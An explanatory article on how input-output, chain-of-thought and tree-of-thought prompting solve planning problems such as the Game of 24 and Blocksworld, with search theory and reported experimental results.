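# Input-output, chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting for planning with large language models, and how their success is measured

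## What makes a problem a planning or search problem?

A large language model takes text as input and produces words likely to follow it. People use such a model to solve problems by writing a prompt for it to continue, and the form of the prompt affects how often the answer is right. Researchers have compared three forms. Input-output (IO) prompting asks the model for the answer directly. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting asks the model to write intermediate steps before its answer, in one continuous text. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced tree-of-thought (ToT) prompting, in which a program searches over partial solutions, calling the model many times to propose and judge them.

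The comparison between these prompting methods matters most on problems where one early mistake ruins every step after it. Artificial intelligence researchers formally described such problems decades before language models existed, and the prompting experiments use terms from that description.

### States, actions and plans

A planning problem has a start state, a set of allowed actions and a goal. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. An action turns one state into another. The goal defines which states count as solved, and a plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the start state to one of them.

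*Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Hamm and Ajanovic, 2026) defines a planning problem as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, S_G, A, f⟩. S is the set of all possible states, s₀ the start state and S_G the set of goal states. A(s) is the set of actions allowed in state s, and f(a, s) is the state that results from taking action a in s. A plan a₁, …, aₘ produces the states sᵢ = f(aᵢ, sᵢ₋₁). It is valid if every action aᵢ belongs to A(sᵢ₋₁) and the final state sₘ belongs to S_G. A plan can therefore fail because it contains a forbidden action, or because all its actions are allowed but the final state is not a goal state.

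The Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle that comes from a card game, is one of two small problems that appear often in this research. The player gets four numbers and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

To see this as a planning problem, take the state to be the numbers still on the table. An action removes two of them and puts back the result of one operation. The solution above then becomes a plan of three actions:

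1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
3. 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves 24 alone.

The goal is the state that contains only the number 24. Some puzzles require fractions along the way. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, the player has to compute 8 ÷ 3, subtract the result from 3 to get 1/3, and divide the other 8 by 1/3.

Blocksworld is a standard test problem for planning programs. Coloured blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand moves them one at a time. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) give language models the rules in plain English. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another block, put down a block, or stack a block on another block. It must be empty before it takes a block, and it can take only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top. It can stack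 a block only onto another clear block. The conditions an action requires are its preconditions, and the changes it makes are its effects. Planning researchers usually write both in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that dates from 1998.

One of the problems from Valmeekam and colleagues starts with a red block on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, with blue and orange on the table. The goal is to have orange on red. Orange can't be picked up first because yellow is on top of it. The shortest valid plan unstacks yellow from orange, puts yellow down, picks up orange and stacks it on red. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when the experiment ran, produced a six-action plan that also unnecessarily took red off blue and put it on the table before moving orange. The plan was still valid, because every action was allowed and the goal held at the end. Most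 experiments on prompting require only a valid plan, not the shortest one.

### Counting the tree

The possible sequences of actions from a start state form a tree with the start state as its root. Each action is a branch to a new state, and a state with no further actions is a leaf. For the Game of 24, the tree is small enough to count by hand.

Two numbers x and y can give six results: x + y, x × y, x − y, y − x, x ÷ y and y ÷ x. Four numbers contain six pairs, so the start state leads to 6 × 6 = 36 states with three numbers each. Each of those states contains three pairs, so it has 3 × 6 = 18 continuations. A state with two numbers contains one pair, so it has 6 continuations.

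| Operations done | Numbers left | Continuations from each state | States at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 36 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 36 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 648 |
| 3 | 1 | none | 3,888 |

The tree has at most 4,573 states. Hamm and Ajanovic computed the trees of actual puzzles and found 3,698 states on average, probably because division by zero is not allowed and some operations give the same result (with a pair of sixes, subtracting in either order gives 0).

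The number of possible states grows much faster in Blocksworld. Five blocks can form 501 different arrangements of stacks, and ten blocks can form nearly 59 million. Blocksworld also has loops. The hand can keep picking up and putting down the same block, so the tree of possible action sequences never ends. In the Game of 24, each action leaves one fewer number, so play ends after three actions.

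### Searching the tree

Search means trying partial solutions in some order, extending some of them and abandoning others. The simplest methods differ only in the order.

Breadth-first search works level by level. On the Game of 24 it generates all 36 states that one operation can produce, then all 648 that two can produce, and then the leaves, until it finds a 24. Because it finishes each level before starting the next, no solution is shorter than the first one it finds. This is useful in Blocksworld but not in the Game of 24, where all solutions have three steps. The program needs enough memory to hold a whole level at once.

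Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before it tries another. The textbook chapter *Uninformed Search Strategies*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, compares the search's list of unfinished paths to a stack from which the program always takes the path it added last. Suppose a depth-first search on 4, 9, 10 and 13 begins with 4 + 9 = 13. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, from which no sequence of operations reaches 24, but the program can establish this only by going through the 18 states and 108 leaves below. It then backtracks, meaning that it returns to an earlier state, in this case the start state, and tries a different operation. In a problem with loops, such as Blocksworld, a depth-first search also needs a record of visited states or a limit on depth, or it may pick up and put down the same block forever.

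Pruning saves this kind of work by cutting off a state and everything below it. If the numbers left are 1, 2 and 3, the largest reachable result is 9, so a program can drop the state immediately. A cut after the first operation removes up to 127 states, the state itself and the 126 beneath it, whereas a cut after the second removes only 7. Early judgements can therefore save more work, but they are also harder because more of the puzzle is still open.

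Most cuts are less safe than that one because they rely on a heuristic, a rule of thumb that estimates how promising a state is. A program can use a heuristic to choose which states to extend first or which to discard, but discarding states this way can lose a solution. In the puzzle with 3, 3, 8 and 8, a rule that discards states with awkward fractions would discard the one holding 8 and 1/3, which is one step from the solution.

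Some pruning rules need no knowledge of arithmetic. Hamm and Ajanovic tested one from classical planning that keeps a state only if it contains some small combination of features that no earlier state had. They found that on average 88.2% of the states in a Game of 24 tree could be pruned this way. Much of even this small tree is therefore redundant, and visiting more states does not always give a search more information.

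The idea that problem solving is a selective search dates to the 1950s. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) described the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic by generating possible steps and evaluating partial solutions. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, about half of them in less than a minute each. An exhaustive method devised for comparison would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon offered the program as a theory of how people solve problems, and Newell and Simon later described problem solving as a path through a tree of partial solutions. Yao and colleagues started from this description. They criticized existing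 prompting methods for neither exploring different continuations of a line of thought nor looking ahead or backtracking.

### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists check whether a search method is sound and complete before they consider its speed. A method is sound if every answer it returns is correct, and complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. Neither property is very useful alone, because a method that never answers is sound and a method that returns every possible sequence of actions is complete.

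Whether a search is sound and complete depends on the parts it is built from. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues define these properties for the two parts that contain the problem's rules. These are the goal test, which reports whether a state is a goal, and the successor function, which lists the states that one action can reach. A sound goal test never accepts a state that is not a goal. In the Game of 24, a tempting mistake is to accept a state holding 24 and 1, even though the 1 is still unused. A successor function is sound if it lists only states that really follow, and complete if it lists all of them. From 6 and 4 it must produce 24, 2 and −2, among others. Leaving out −2 will not make the search return a wrong answer, but the search may miss a solution that passes through a negative number.

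When the goal test and the successor function are both sound and complete, an exhaustive search of a finite tree either finds a solution or shows that none exists. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) built such a search for the Game of 24. A language model wrote the two functions as ordinary code, with corrections from a person, and a breadth-first search used that code to solve every puzzle in the test collection. The whole procedure took only a few calls to the model.

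A method in which the model itself writes each next state and decides which states to keep guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. The model may write 13 − 9 = 5, or discard a state from which 24 can be reached. Katz and colleagues object to such methods on these grounds. Their objection concerns what a method can guarantee. An unsound method may still be right most of the time, and only an experiment can show how often.

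For these problems, soundness is easy to add afterwards with a sound verifier, a program that accepts only correct answers. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024) uses SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, to simplify a proposed expression and compare the result with 24. A full check must also confirm that the expression uses each given number once, because otherwise it would accept 12 + 12 for every puzzle. For Blocksworld, Valmeekam and colleagues use VAL, a program that checks plans against the formal rules. A verifier can filter out wrong answers, but it cannot find a solution that the search missed.

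### How a language model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, from left to right, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far, and the software draws one and appends it. The probability of a whole text x₁, …, xₙ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it:

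p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This procedure never deletes a token. If the model's first line on 4, 9, 10 and 13 is "4 + 9 = 13", it has entered a branch with no solution, and later tokens build on that line. The model can still backtrack by writing that the attempt has failed and starting another, but only if it generates those words. An external search program can return to any earlier state regardless of what the model wrote last.

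Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. The sampling temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they become about 64% and 36% at 0.7, and about 98% and 2% at 0.1. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the answer repeatable. A small difference near the start can send the rest of the answer down another branch of the tree.

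At any temperature above 0, a model often solves a given puzzle on only some attempts, perhaps seven out of a hundred. Valmeekam and colleagues avoided this variation by setting the temperature to 0 and taking one plan for each problem. Yao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, drew 100 input-output answers and 100 chain-of-thought answers to each Game of 24 puzzle, and reported the average.

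## How do input-output and chain-of-thought prompting produce a plan?

Input-output and chain-of-thought prompting both produce a plan in a single call to the model, and no program checks or interrupts the text before it ends. They differ only in what the prompt leads the model to write.

Let x be the problem, including the wording of the prompt around it, and let y be the answer. Input-output prompting draws the answer directly from the model's probabilities, where the sign ~ means "drawn at random from":

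y ~ p(y | x)

Chain-of-thought prompting draws the intermediate steps z₁, …, zₙ and the answer together:

(z₁, …, zₙ, y) ~ p(z₁, …, zₙ, y | x)

Each step depends on the ones already written, so a correct intermediate result helps the model get later steps right, and a wrong one makes errors in them more likely.

### What the two prompts contain

For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt. Each input-output example gives four numbers and a finished expression. The chain-of-thought version adds three equations in between, each followed by the numbers still left. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reprints a five-example chain-of-thought prompt adapted for making training data, in which the model also receives the final answer and has to supply the steps.

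| Part of the example | Input-output | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 4, 9, 10, 13 |
| Step 1 | | 13 − 10 = 3, leaving 3, 4 and 9 |
| Step 2 | | 9 − 3 = 6, leaving 4 and 6 |
| Step 3 | | 4 × 6 = 24, leaving 24 |
| Answer | 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)) = 24 | 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)) = 24 |

The numbers left after each equation are the state of the puzzle, so a model that follows the chain-of-thought format can read the current state from what it has already written. With the input-output format, it has to keep track of the state internally. It also has to write the expression in an awkward order. In this example, the last operation, multiplying by 4, comes first in the text, so the model needs most of the solution before it writes anything.

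The five chains all go straight to 24, with no mistakes or abandoned attempts, so a model that imitates them will produce something that looks like a solution whether or not it has found one. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the numbers 1, 5, 10 and 11. The chain computes 11 − 10 = 1, then 1 × 1 = 1, then 5 × 1 = 5, which uses up the numbers. It then gives ((11 − 10) × 1) × 5 − 1 = 24 as its answer, but this expression equals 4 and uses the 1 twice.

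The examples in the prompt may be part of the cause. Sel and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, simple sums such as 11 − 2 after correct example sums that all had the same result. The more examples they added, the less likely the model was to answer correctly. All five examples in the Game of 24 prompt end in 24, so they probably have the same effect.

### How three symbols can decide the outcome

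Suppose the model gets 4, 9, 10 and 13 as a new puzzle. The chain 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24 solves it. A chain that starts with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which is the dead end from the depth-first search example.

The numbers 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24. The last operation must combine one of them with the result of the other two. If 10 is used last, the two 13s would have to make 14, 34, −14, 2.4, 240 or 5/12, but they can make only 26, 169, 0 or 1. If a 13 is used last, 10 and the other 13 would have to make 11, 37, −11, 24/13, 312 or 13/24, but they can make only 23, 130, 3, −3, 10/13 or 13/10.

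The same check on all 36 possible first operations shows how narrow the way to a solution is:

| Numbers combined first | Operations that keep 24 reachable | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | none | 6 |
| 4 and 10 | 10 − 4, 4 − 10 | 4 |
| 4 and 13 | none | 6 |
| 9 and 10 | 9 + 10 | 5 |
| 9 and 13 | 13 − 9, 9 − 13 | 4 |
| 10 and 13 | 13 − 10, 10 − 13 | 4 |

Only seven of the 36 possible first operations can lead to a solution, so a model that chose at random would make this puzzle unsolvable about 81% of the time before finishing its first equation. The later steps leave no more room for error. After 13 − 9 = 4, the only useful step is 10 − 4 = 6, and then the only way to reach 24 is 4 × 6.

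Yao and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-4's chains. They counted a chain as failed at the first step that was invalid or made 24 unreachable. Around 60% of the chains failed at the first step, after roughly three symbols, such as "4 + 9". They attribute this to left-to-right writing. About 4% of all chains ended in a correct answer, so only about one in ten of the 40% or so that got past the first step solved the puzzle.

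If a chain never goes back to change an earlier step, its chance of success is the product of the chances that each step keeps the goal reachable, given that the earlier steps did. With a 90% chance at each step, a three-step chain succeeds 73% of the time and a twenty-step chain 12% of the time. Long plans are therefore difficult even for a model that rarely makes a mistake.

### Voting over many chains

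Since chains vary from one sample to the next, an obvious remedy is to draw many of them. Self-consistency, which researchers introduced in 2022, does this. The software draws k chains for the same problem at a temperature above 0, ignores the reasoning in each, and returns the answer that occurs most often. The vote estimates which answer has the highest total probability over all possible chains:

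p(y | x) = Σ p(z₁, …, zₙ | x) × p(y | x, z₁, …, zₙ)

where the sum runs over every chain the model could write.

Voting selects the most common answer more reliably than a single chain does, so it helps only if that answer is right. If each of five independent chains has a 60% chance of being right, and all the wrong chains give the same answer, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each chain has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single chain. Wrong answers usually differ from one another, so a correct answer can win with much less than half the votes.

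This works well when few answers are possible and different chains of correct reasoning end in the same one. A school arithmetic problem has one number as its answer, so correct chains agree on it even when their steps differ. In the Game of 24 the target is always 24, so the vote has to be on the expression, and there are several correct ones. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) and 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)) are both correct but are counted separately. Even (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) is counted separately from the first unless the program recognises them as the same solution. The votes for correct expressions can therefore be split, and a common mistake can get more votes than any of them.

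Voting has the same problem with Blocksworld plans. The four-action plan and GPT-4's six-action plan from the earlier example both put orange on red, but a vote would count them as different answers. Voting over 100 chains per puzzle raised GPT-4's success on the Game of 24 only from 4% to 9%.

### When one chain should be enough

A single chain does solve many problems, so it would be useful to know in advance which ones. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, looked for an answer in learning theory. They start from description length, the number of bits it takes to write down what a predictor has to learn. For a predictor h with description length |h|, trained on m examples, a standard theorem states that with probability greater than 1 − δ

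expected error ≤ training error + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

A predictor with a shorter description therefore needs fewer examples to reach the same guarantee.

Kang and colleagues then treat the model as if it learned by filling in a lookup table. If the model answers directly, a problem with N variables that can each take K values needs a table with Kᴺ entries. A chain breaks the problem into steps, and a step that depends on two variables needs only K² entries. For four cards with values from 1 to 13, the whole puzzle needs 28,561 entries, while one arithmetic operation needs 169.

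A chain also needs a policy, a rule for choosing the next step, and the tasks differ most in how hard that rule is. In grade-school maths the policy is simple: find an equation with only one unknown, solve it, and repeat. This policy can solve 49 of the 50 problems that Kang and colleagues took from GSM8K, a collection of such problems. Nobody knows a simple policy for the Game of 24, and a table of good moves again needs about Kᴺ entries. In this game, a chain makes the arithmetic easy but leaves the choice of operations as hard as before.

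A poor choice can also do more harm in the Game of 24 than in a school problem. Each operation in the game uses up two numbers, whereas working out an unnecessary quantity in a school problem leaves everything already known still available.

Kang and colleagues tested this reasoning on six tasks. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for most tasks they also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, by training it further on examples of the task.

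| Task | How hard is the next step to choose? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | Easy | Chains beat direct answers. Tree search did about as well as a chain, and voting did better for the same number of tokens. |
| Questions that need facts from several paragraphs | Easy | Chains beat direct answers, by a smaller margin with GPT-4. Voting came out slightly ahead of tree search. |
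| Picking non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum | Easy, with a known procedure | Chains that wrote out every value did over 20% better than chains that left some implicit. |
| Finding a flight route between two cities | Moderate | With GPT-3.5, tree search beat a direct route, mostly for smaller cities. |
| Game of 24 | Hard | Tree search clearly beat chains and direct answers. |
| Blocksworld with four blocks | Hard, for the shortest plan | Chains did about as well as direct answers, and voting helped a little. |

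The fine-tuning results are the strongest evidence, because the model learned from far more than five examples. In grade-school maths, Llama 2 learned more from 1,000 worked chains than from 7,000 bare answers. In the Game of 24, the model solved none of the test puzzles after fine-tuning on 1,200 solution chains, and it did no better when trained on answers alone. More examples might have helped, but a shortage of examples in the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

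The theory fits some tasks better than others. Computational hardness describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, and the Game of 24 has only four numbers. Kang and colleagues know of no hardness result for the game itself, but they note that a generalised version, with any number of cards, any target and a restricted set of operations, is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

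Blocksworld is a more serious problem for the argument. Finding the shortest plan is NP-complete, but most experiments accept any valid plan, and the model can produce one by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. By the reasoning of Kang and colleagues, a single chain should be able to do this. Their own results suggest that at least part of the difficulty was applying the rules correctly, which more searching doesn't fix. Tree search with simple prompts did worse than direct answers because the model kept proposing forbidden actions. It did best once the prompt had the model explain why each action was allowed before proposing it.

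### Writing the search into the chain

Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, make a related distinction between myopic problems, which can be solved by a predetermined series of steps without considering later consequences, and planning problems, which require looking ahead, questioning earlier steps and going back. They give three reasons why chain-of-thought prompting does badly on planning problems. It follows one line of thought when the problem calls for several, it has no built-in way to detect and correct early mistakes, and it leads the model to copy the structure of the examples even when the new problem needs something else.

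These objections apply to chains like the examples in the table above. A chain can also backtrack in words, and Sel and colleagues had already shown in 2024 how to prompt for this. Their worked examples include the search as well as the solution. To make 24 from 1, 5, 10 and 11, the text starts with 11 − 1, goes through other first operations, and reaches 11 + 1 = 12 on the fifth attempt. It continues with 12 + 10 and 12 − 10, lists what each could lead to, and then reaches 12 × 10 = 120 and 120 ÷ 5 = 24.

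Sel and colleagues prove that a model able to write out enough intermediate tokens can in principle solve any problem that a computer solves in a comparable number of steps, including problems that take exponentially many steps. But a chain that listed every state of one Game of 24 puzzle, which can have up to 4,573, would run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a written search, like any other, has to be selective.

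Kang and colleagues found that the ability to search in writing depends on the model. They had models find routes by writing out an entire breadth-first search over flight connections as one chain. GPT-3.5 did about as well this way as when an external program ran the search, even with no worked example. GPT-4, otherwise the better model, did less well, particularly without examples. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 did better with written-out searches than with chains that named only the route, given the same number of flight connections in training.

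One of Sel, Jia and Jin's two extensions of the 2024 prompts was to replace the search examples written by people with largely random ones. They built each example from one successful and four failed attempts at a problem, jumping at random between pieces of them and always finishing with the steps that reach the goal. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 70% of puzzles with the random examples and 71% with the human ones. Evidently the examples did not need to show clever choices, only that an attempt can fail and that the text then continues with another.

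The second change was to make the examples restate the current state at intervals. One Blocksworld example unstacks D from A, puts D down, and then records that D is on the table and that A is on C, which is on B. The two changes can be compared separately on Blocksworld and on Logistics, a standard planning problem in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages within and between cities. The figures are the percentages of problems that GPT-4 solved with a valid plan.

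| Worked examples in the prompt | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 35 | 14 |
| Search with backtracking, written by people | 45 | 24 |
| Search with backtracking, mostly random | 44 | 24 |
| Search written by people, with restated states | 84 | 80 |
| Mostly random search, with restated states | 82 | 80 |

Demonstrating search added about 10 percentage points on each problem, and restating the state added 39 more on Blocksworld and 56 more on Logistics. This suggests that GPT-4 failed on these two problems less often because it didn't explore than because it lost track of where the blocks or packages were and chose actions for a situation that no longer existed.

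Sel, Jia and Jin found further support for this reading in 200 Logistics problems for which Llama 3.1 70B wrote plans of at least 20 actions. They sampled the states the model assumed along the way and compared them with the states its actions would have produced. The model made far fewer errors when the prompt taught it to restate the state. This agrees with what Kang and colleagues found when they made the reasons for each action explicit.

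Some of the gain may have other causes. The chain-of-thought answers on Blocksworld averaged only 67 tokens, about the length of a short plan without reasoning, while the answers in the last row averaged 313. The baseline may therefore have been close to input-output prompting in practice. Sel, Jia and Jin's Blocksworld example also explains which part of the goal to satisfy first and why the blocks above B must come off, so the prompt gives the model some strategy as well as the format.

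The benefit also depended on the size of the model. On Blocksworld, the prompts with random search and restated states raised Llama 3.1 405B from 25% to 77% and the 70B version from 6% to 52%. The smallest, 8B version only went from 4% to 5%, probably because it made too many mistakes in single steps for a second or third attempt to help.

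## How does tree-of-thought prompting search for a plan?

Tree-of-thought prompting replaces the single model call of the other two methods with a program that calls the model in a loop. The program prompts the model for several possible next steps, has it rate how promising each one is, drops the weak ones and repeats the process from the rest. If the model proposes a step that can't lead to a solution, such as 4 + 9 = 13, only that branch of the search fails.

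Yao and colleagues use the same notation for trees as for chains. The root of the tree is the problem x. Every other node is a state s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], which contains the problem and the thoughts so far, and each branch adds one thought. Anyone who applies the method to a new problem has to choose what counts as one thought, how the model generates and evaluates candidates, and in what order the program searches the tree.

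### What counts as a thought

In tree-of-thought prompting, a person decides beforehand how long each step, or thought, should be, whereas in a chain of thought the model decides as it writes. A thought should be small enough for the model to write several promising and different versions, and big enough for the model to judge whether it helps. One token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to write coherently. In the Game of 24, a thought is one equation, so the tree has three levels. In a crossword, it is one word for one clue. Yao and colleagues also used a writing task in which four given sentences must end the four paragraphs of a passage. The only intermediate thought in that task is a short plan for the passage.

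In a planning problem, the obvious choice for a thought is a single action, but *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) points out that a thought in Blocksworld can also be a sequence of related actions. Longer thoughts make the tree shallower, but the model can then make several mistakes before the program cuts the branch.

This choice gives the model some help, because a person has already decided that a solution consists of three equations, each using up two numbers.

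### Generating candidates

The model can produce candidate thoughts in two ways. In sampling, the program sends the same chain-of-thought prompt k times and gets k independent thoughts:

z⁽ʲ⁾ ~ p(zᵢ₊₁ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ), for j = 1, …, k

In proposing, one call produces the whole list:

[z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵏ⁾] ~ p(zᵢ₊₁⁽¹⁾, …, zᵢ₊₁⁽ᵏ⁾ | s)

Yao and colleagues sample thoughts independently when each thought is long, because two independently written plans for a passage will rarely be the same. Short thoughts, such as equations and crossword words, would repeat if sampled this way, so the model writes them as a list, with the earlier items in its context as it generates each new one.

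*Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a walkthrough on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reprints the prompts from the original code. The propose prompt for the Game of 24 has one example, which lists eight possible next steps for the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14. Each step, such as 14 − 8 = 6, is shown with the numbers left afterwards. After the example come the numbers for which the model must propose steps. The prompt does not state the rules of the game or the target of 24. The same prompt is used at all three levels, even though later states have fewer numbers than the example.

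Eight proposals cover less than a quarter of the 36 possible first operations, and the example probably influences which ones the model picks. None of the example's eight results is negative, a fraction or larger than 16. GPT-4 sometimes proposes operations with other kinds of results. Given 3 and 8, it proposed 8 ÷ 3 but rounded the result to 2.67. In the puzzle with 3, 3, 8 and 8, that rounding is enough to miss the solution, because 3 − 2.67 = 0.33 and 8 ÷ 0.33 is about 24.24, not 24.

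Lists don't prevent all repetition either. For 1, 1, 1 and 8, four of the seven steps GPT-4 listed multiplied or divided by 1, all leaving 1, 1 and 8. Sharon adds that models trained on human preferences tend to return to a few likely lines of reasoning, so a list may be less varied than independent samples.

Independent samples can also be very similar. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had models write eight responses to each of a set of creative prompts and counted how many were really different. With one-level trees and sampling, the average was 2.27 at a temperature of 0.7 and 2.78 at 1.0. Creative writing is very different from planning, but in planning too, k samples may give far fewer than k alternatives.

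### Judging partial solutions

The state evaluator is a prompt that asks the model to judge how promising a partial solution is. It can ask the model to value each state separately, or show it all the states together and ask it to vote for the best.

In the Game of 24, the model evaluates each state separately. The prompt contains eight examples, each with the remaining numbers, a few trial calculations and a label. Yao and colleagues name the labels "sure", "maybe" and "impossible", although the prompt uses "likely" instead of "maybe". The model can reach a label by looking ahead (10 and 14 are "sure" because 10 + 14 = 24) or by a rough sense of size (1, 3 and 3 are "impossible" because they are too small). Yao and colleagues expect looking ahead to promote good states and the sense of size to eliminate bad ones, and they say the judgements need only be approximately helpful.

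The examples in the prompt are only approximately right. Two of them are labelled "likely", and each shows two failed calculations followed by the remark that the numbers are in a reasonable range. One uses 5, 6 and 6, which can make 24 (5 × 6 − 6), but the other uses 5, 7 and 8, which cannot.

The program prompts GPT-4 for three labels per state and adds up their scores, counting "sure" as 20, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0.001. A state with one "sure" and two "impossible" labels gets 20.002, far more than the 3 points for three "maybe" labels. The weights are ad hoc, but favouring "sure" makes sense because the model normally gives that label after writing an expression that equals 24, whereas it gives "impossible" after failing to find one in a few attempts. The three labels often agree, but in one run of the walkthrough the state 1, 2 and 8 scored 21.001, which means GPT-4 gave each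 label once. The right label was "sure", since (1 + 2) × 8 = 24.

Voting suits cases where a state is hard to value by itself, such as a plan for a passage. In the writing task, the model produces five plans and votes on them five times. The program keeps the winner, and the model then repeats the process with five passages based on that plan. Sharon notes that a vote only ranks the states being compared. It gives no score for comparing them with states from another part of the tree.

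A rule-based program can judge partial solutions in place of the model. *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) describes a separate system with the same name, also introduced in May 2023, and tests it on Sudoku. A rule-based checker rejects invalid grids, and a controller directs the backtracking.

### The two search algorithms

Yao and colleagues give one algorithm based on breadth-first search and one based on depth-first search. The breadth-first version works as follows:

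1. Start with a set that contains only the problem.
2. For each state in the set, have the model generate candidate thoughts, and make a new state from each.
3. Have the model evaluate all the new states.
4. Keep the b states with the highest values and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the states contain T thoughts.
6. Have the model write an answer from the state with the highest value.

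Ordinary breadth-first search keeps every state on a level. Beam search keeps only the best few, which stops the tree from growing exponentially. With eight proposals per state and the best five states kept (b = 5), the three levels of a Game of 24 tree have 8, 40 and 40 new states, instead of 8, 64 and 512. However, the program never returns to a state it has dropped.

The depth-first version takes a state and a step number t, starting from the problem itself:

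1. If the state already has T thoughts, have the model write an answer and record it.
2. Otherwise, have the model generate candidate thoughts, and sort them with the most promising first.
3. If the next candidate's value is above a threshold v_th, run the whole procedure on it. If not, skip it and everything below it.
4. When no candidates remain, backtrack to the parent state and continue with its next candidate.

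The threshold determines how much the program prunes. The walkthrough sets it at 3 for the Game of 24 and keeps states that score at least 3. Three "maybe" labels score exactly 3, so the state is kept, while two "maybe" labels and one "impossible" score 2.001, so the branch is cut. Unlike b, the threshold doesn't limit how many states survive, so the program prunes nothing if the model answers "maybe" every time.

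Yao and colleagues used the breadth-first version for the Game of 24 and the writing task, where the trees are shallow, and the depth-first version for crosswords, which take five to ten steps. Sharon finds the same pattern in later systems, which tend to compare many alternatives before going deeper when solutions are short, and to follow one path to its end first when solutions are longer. Several of these systems use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many complete continuations and uses their results to choose where to search next.

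*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) removes the evaluation prompt. The program always extends the state with the smallest d/π, where d is the state's depth and π is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the thoughts leading to it. For example, it extends a state at depth 2 with π = 0.5 (d/π = 4) before a state at depth 1 with π = 0.2 (d/π = 5). The search stops at the first solution. This method saves calls to the model, but it assumes that the thoughts the model gives high probability are also the ones that succeed. That assumption is doubtful in the Game of 24, where about 60% of GPT-4's chains went wrong at the first step.

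### One puzzle, level by level

The puzzle 4, 9, 10 and 13 shows how the parts work together. Suppose the model proposes the eight first steps below and tries two or three calculations on each before labelling it. The labels are plausible examples, but the last column is exact.

| First step | Numbers left | Label | Kept with b = 5? | Can it still reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | no | no |
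| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure | yes | yes, (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | yes | yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | sure | yes | yes, (9 − 3) × 4 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe | yes | no |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | maybe | yes | no |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | maybe | no | no |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | maybe | no | yes, (19 − 13) × 4 |

Yao and colleagues use 10, 13 and 13 to illustrate how the model rules out a state. The model computes (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, and labels the state "impossible" because the numbers are too big. The three states labeled "sure" take the first three places. Four "maybe" states tie for the last two places, and the program picks the two that the model listed first. It therefore drops 4, 13 and 19, which leads to a solution, and keeps two dead ends.

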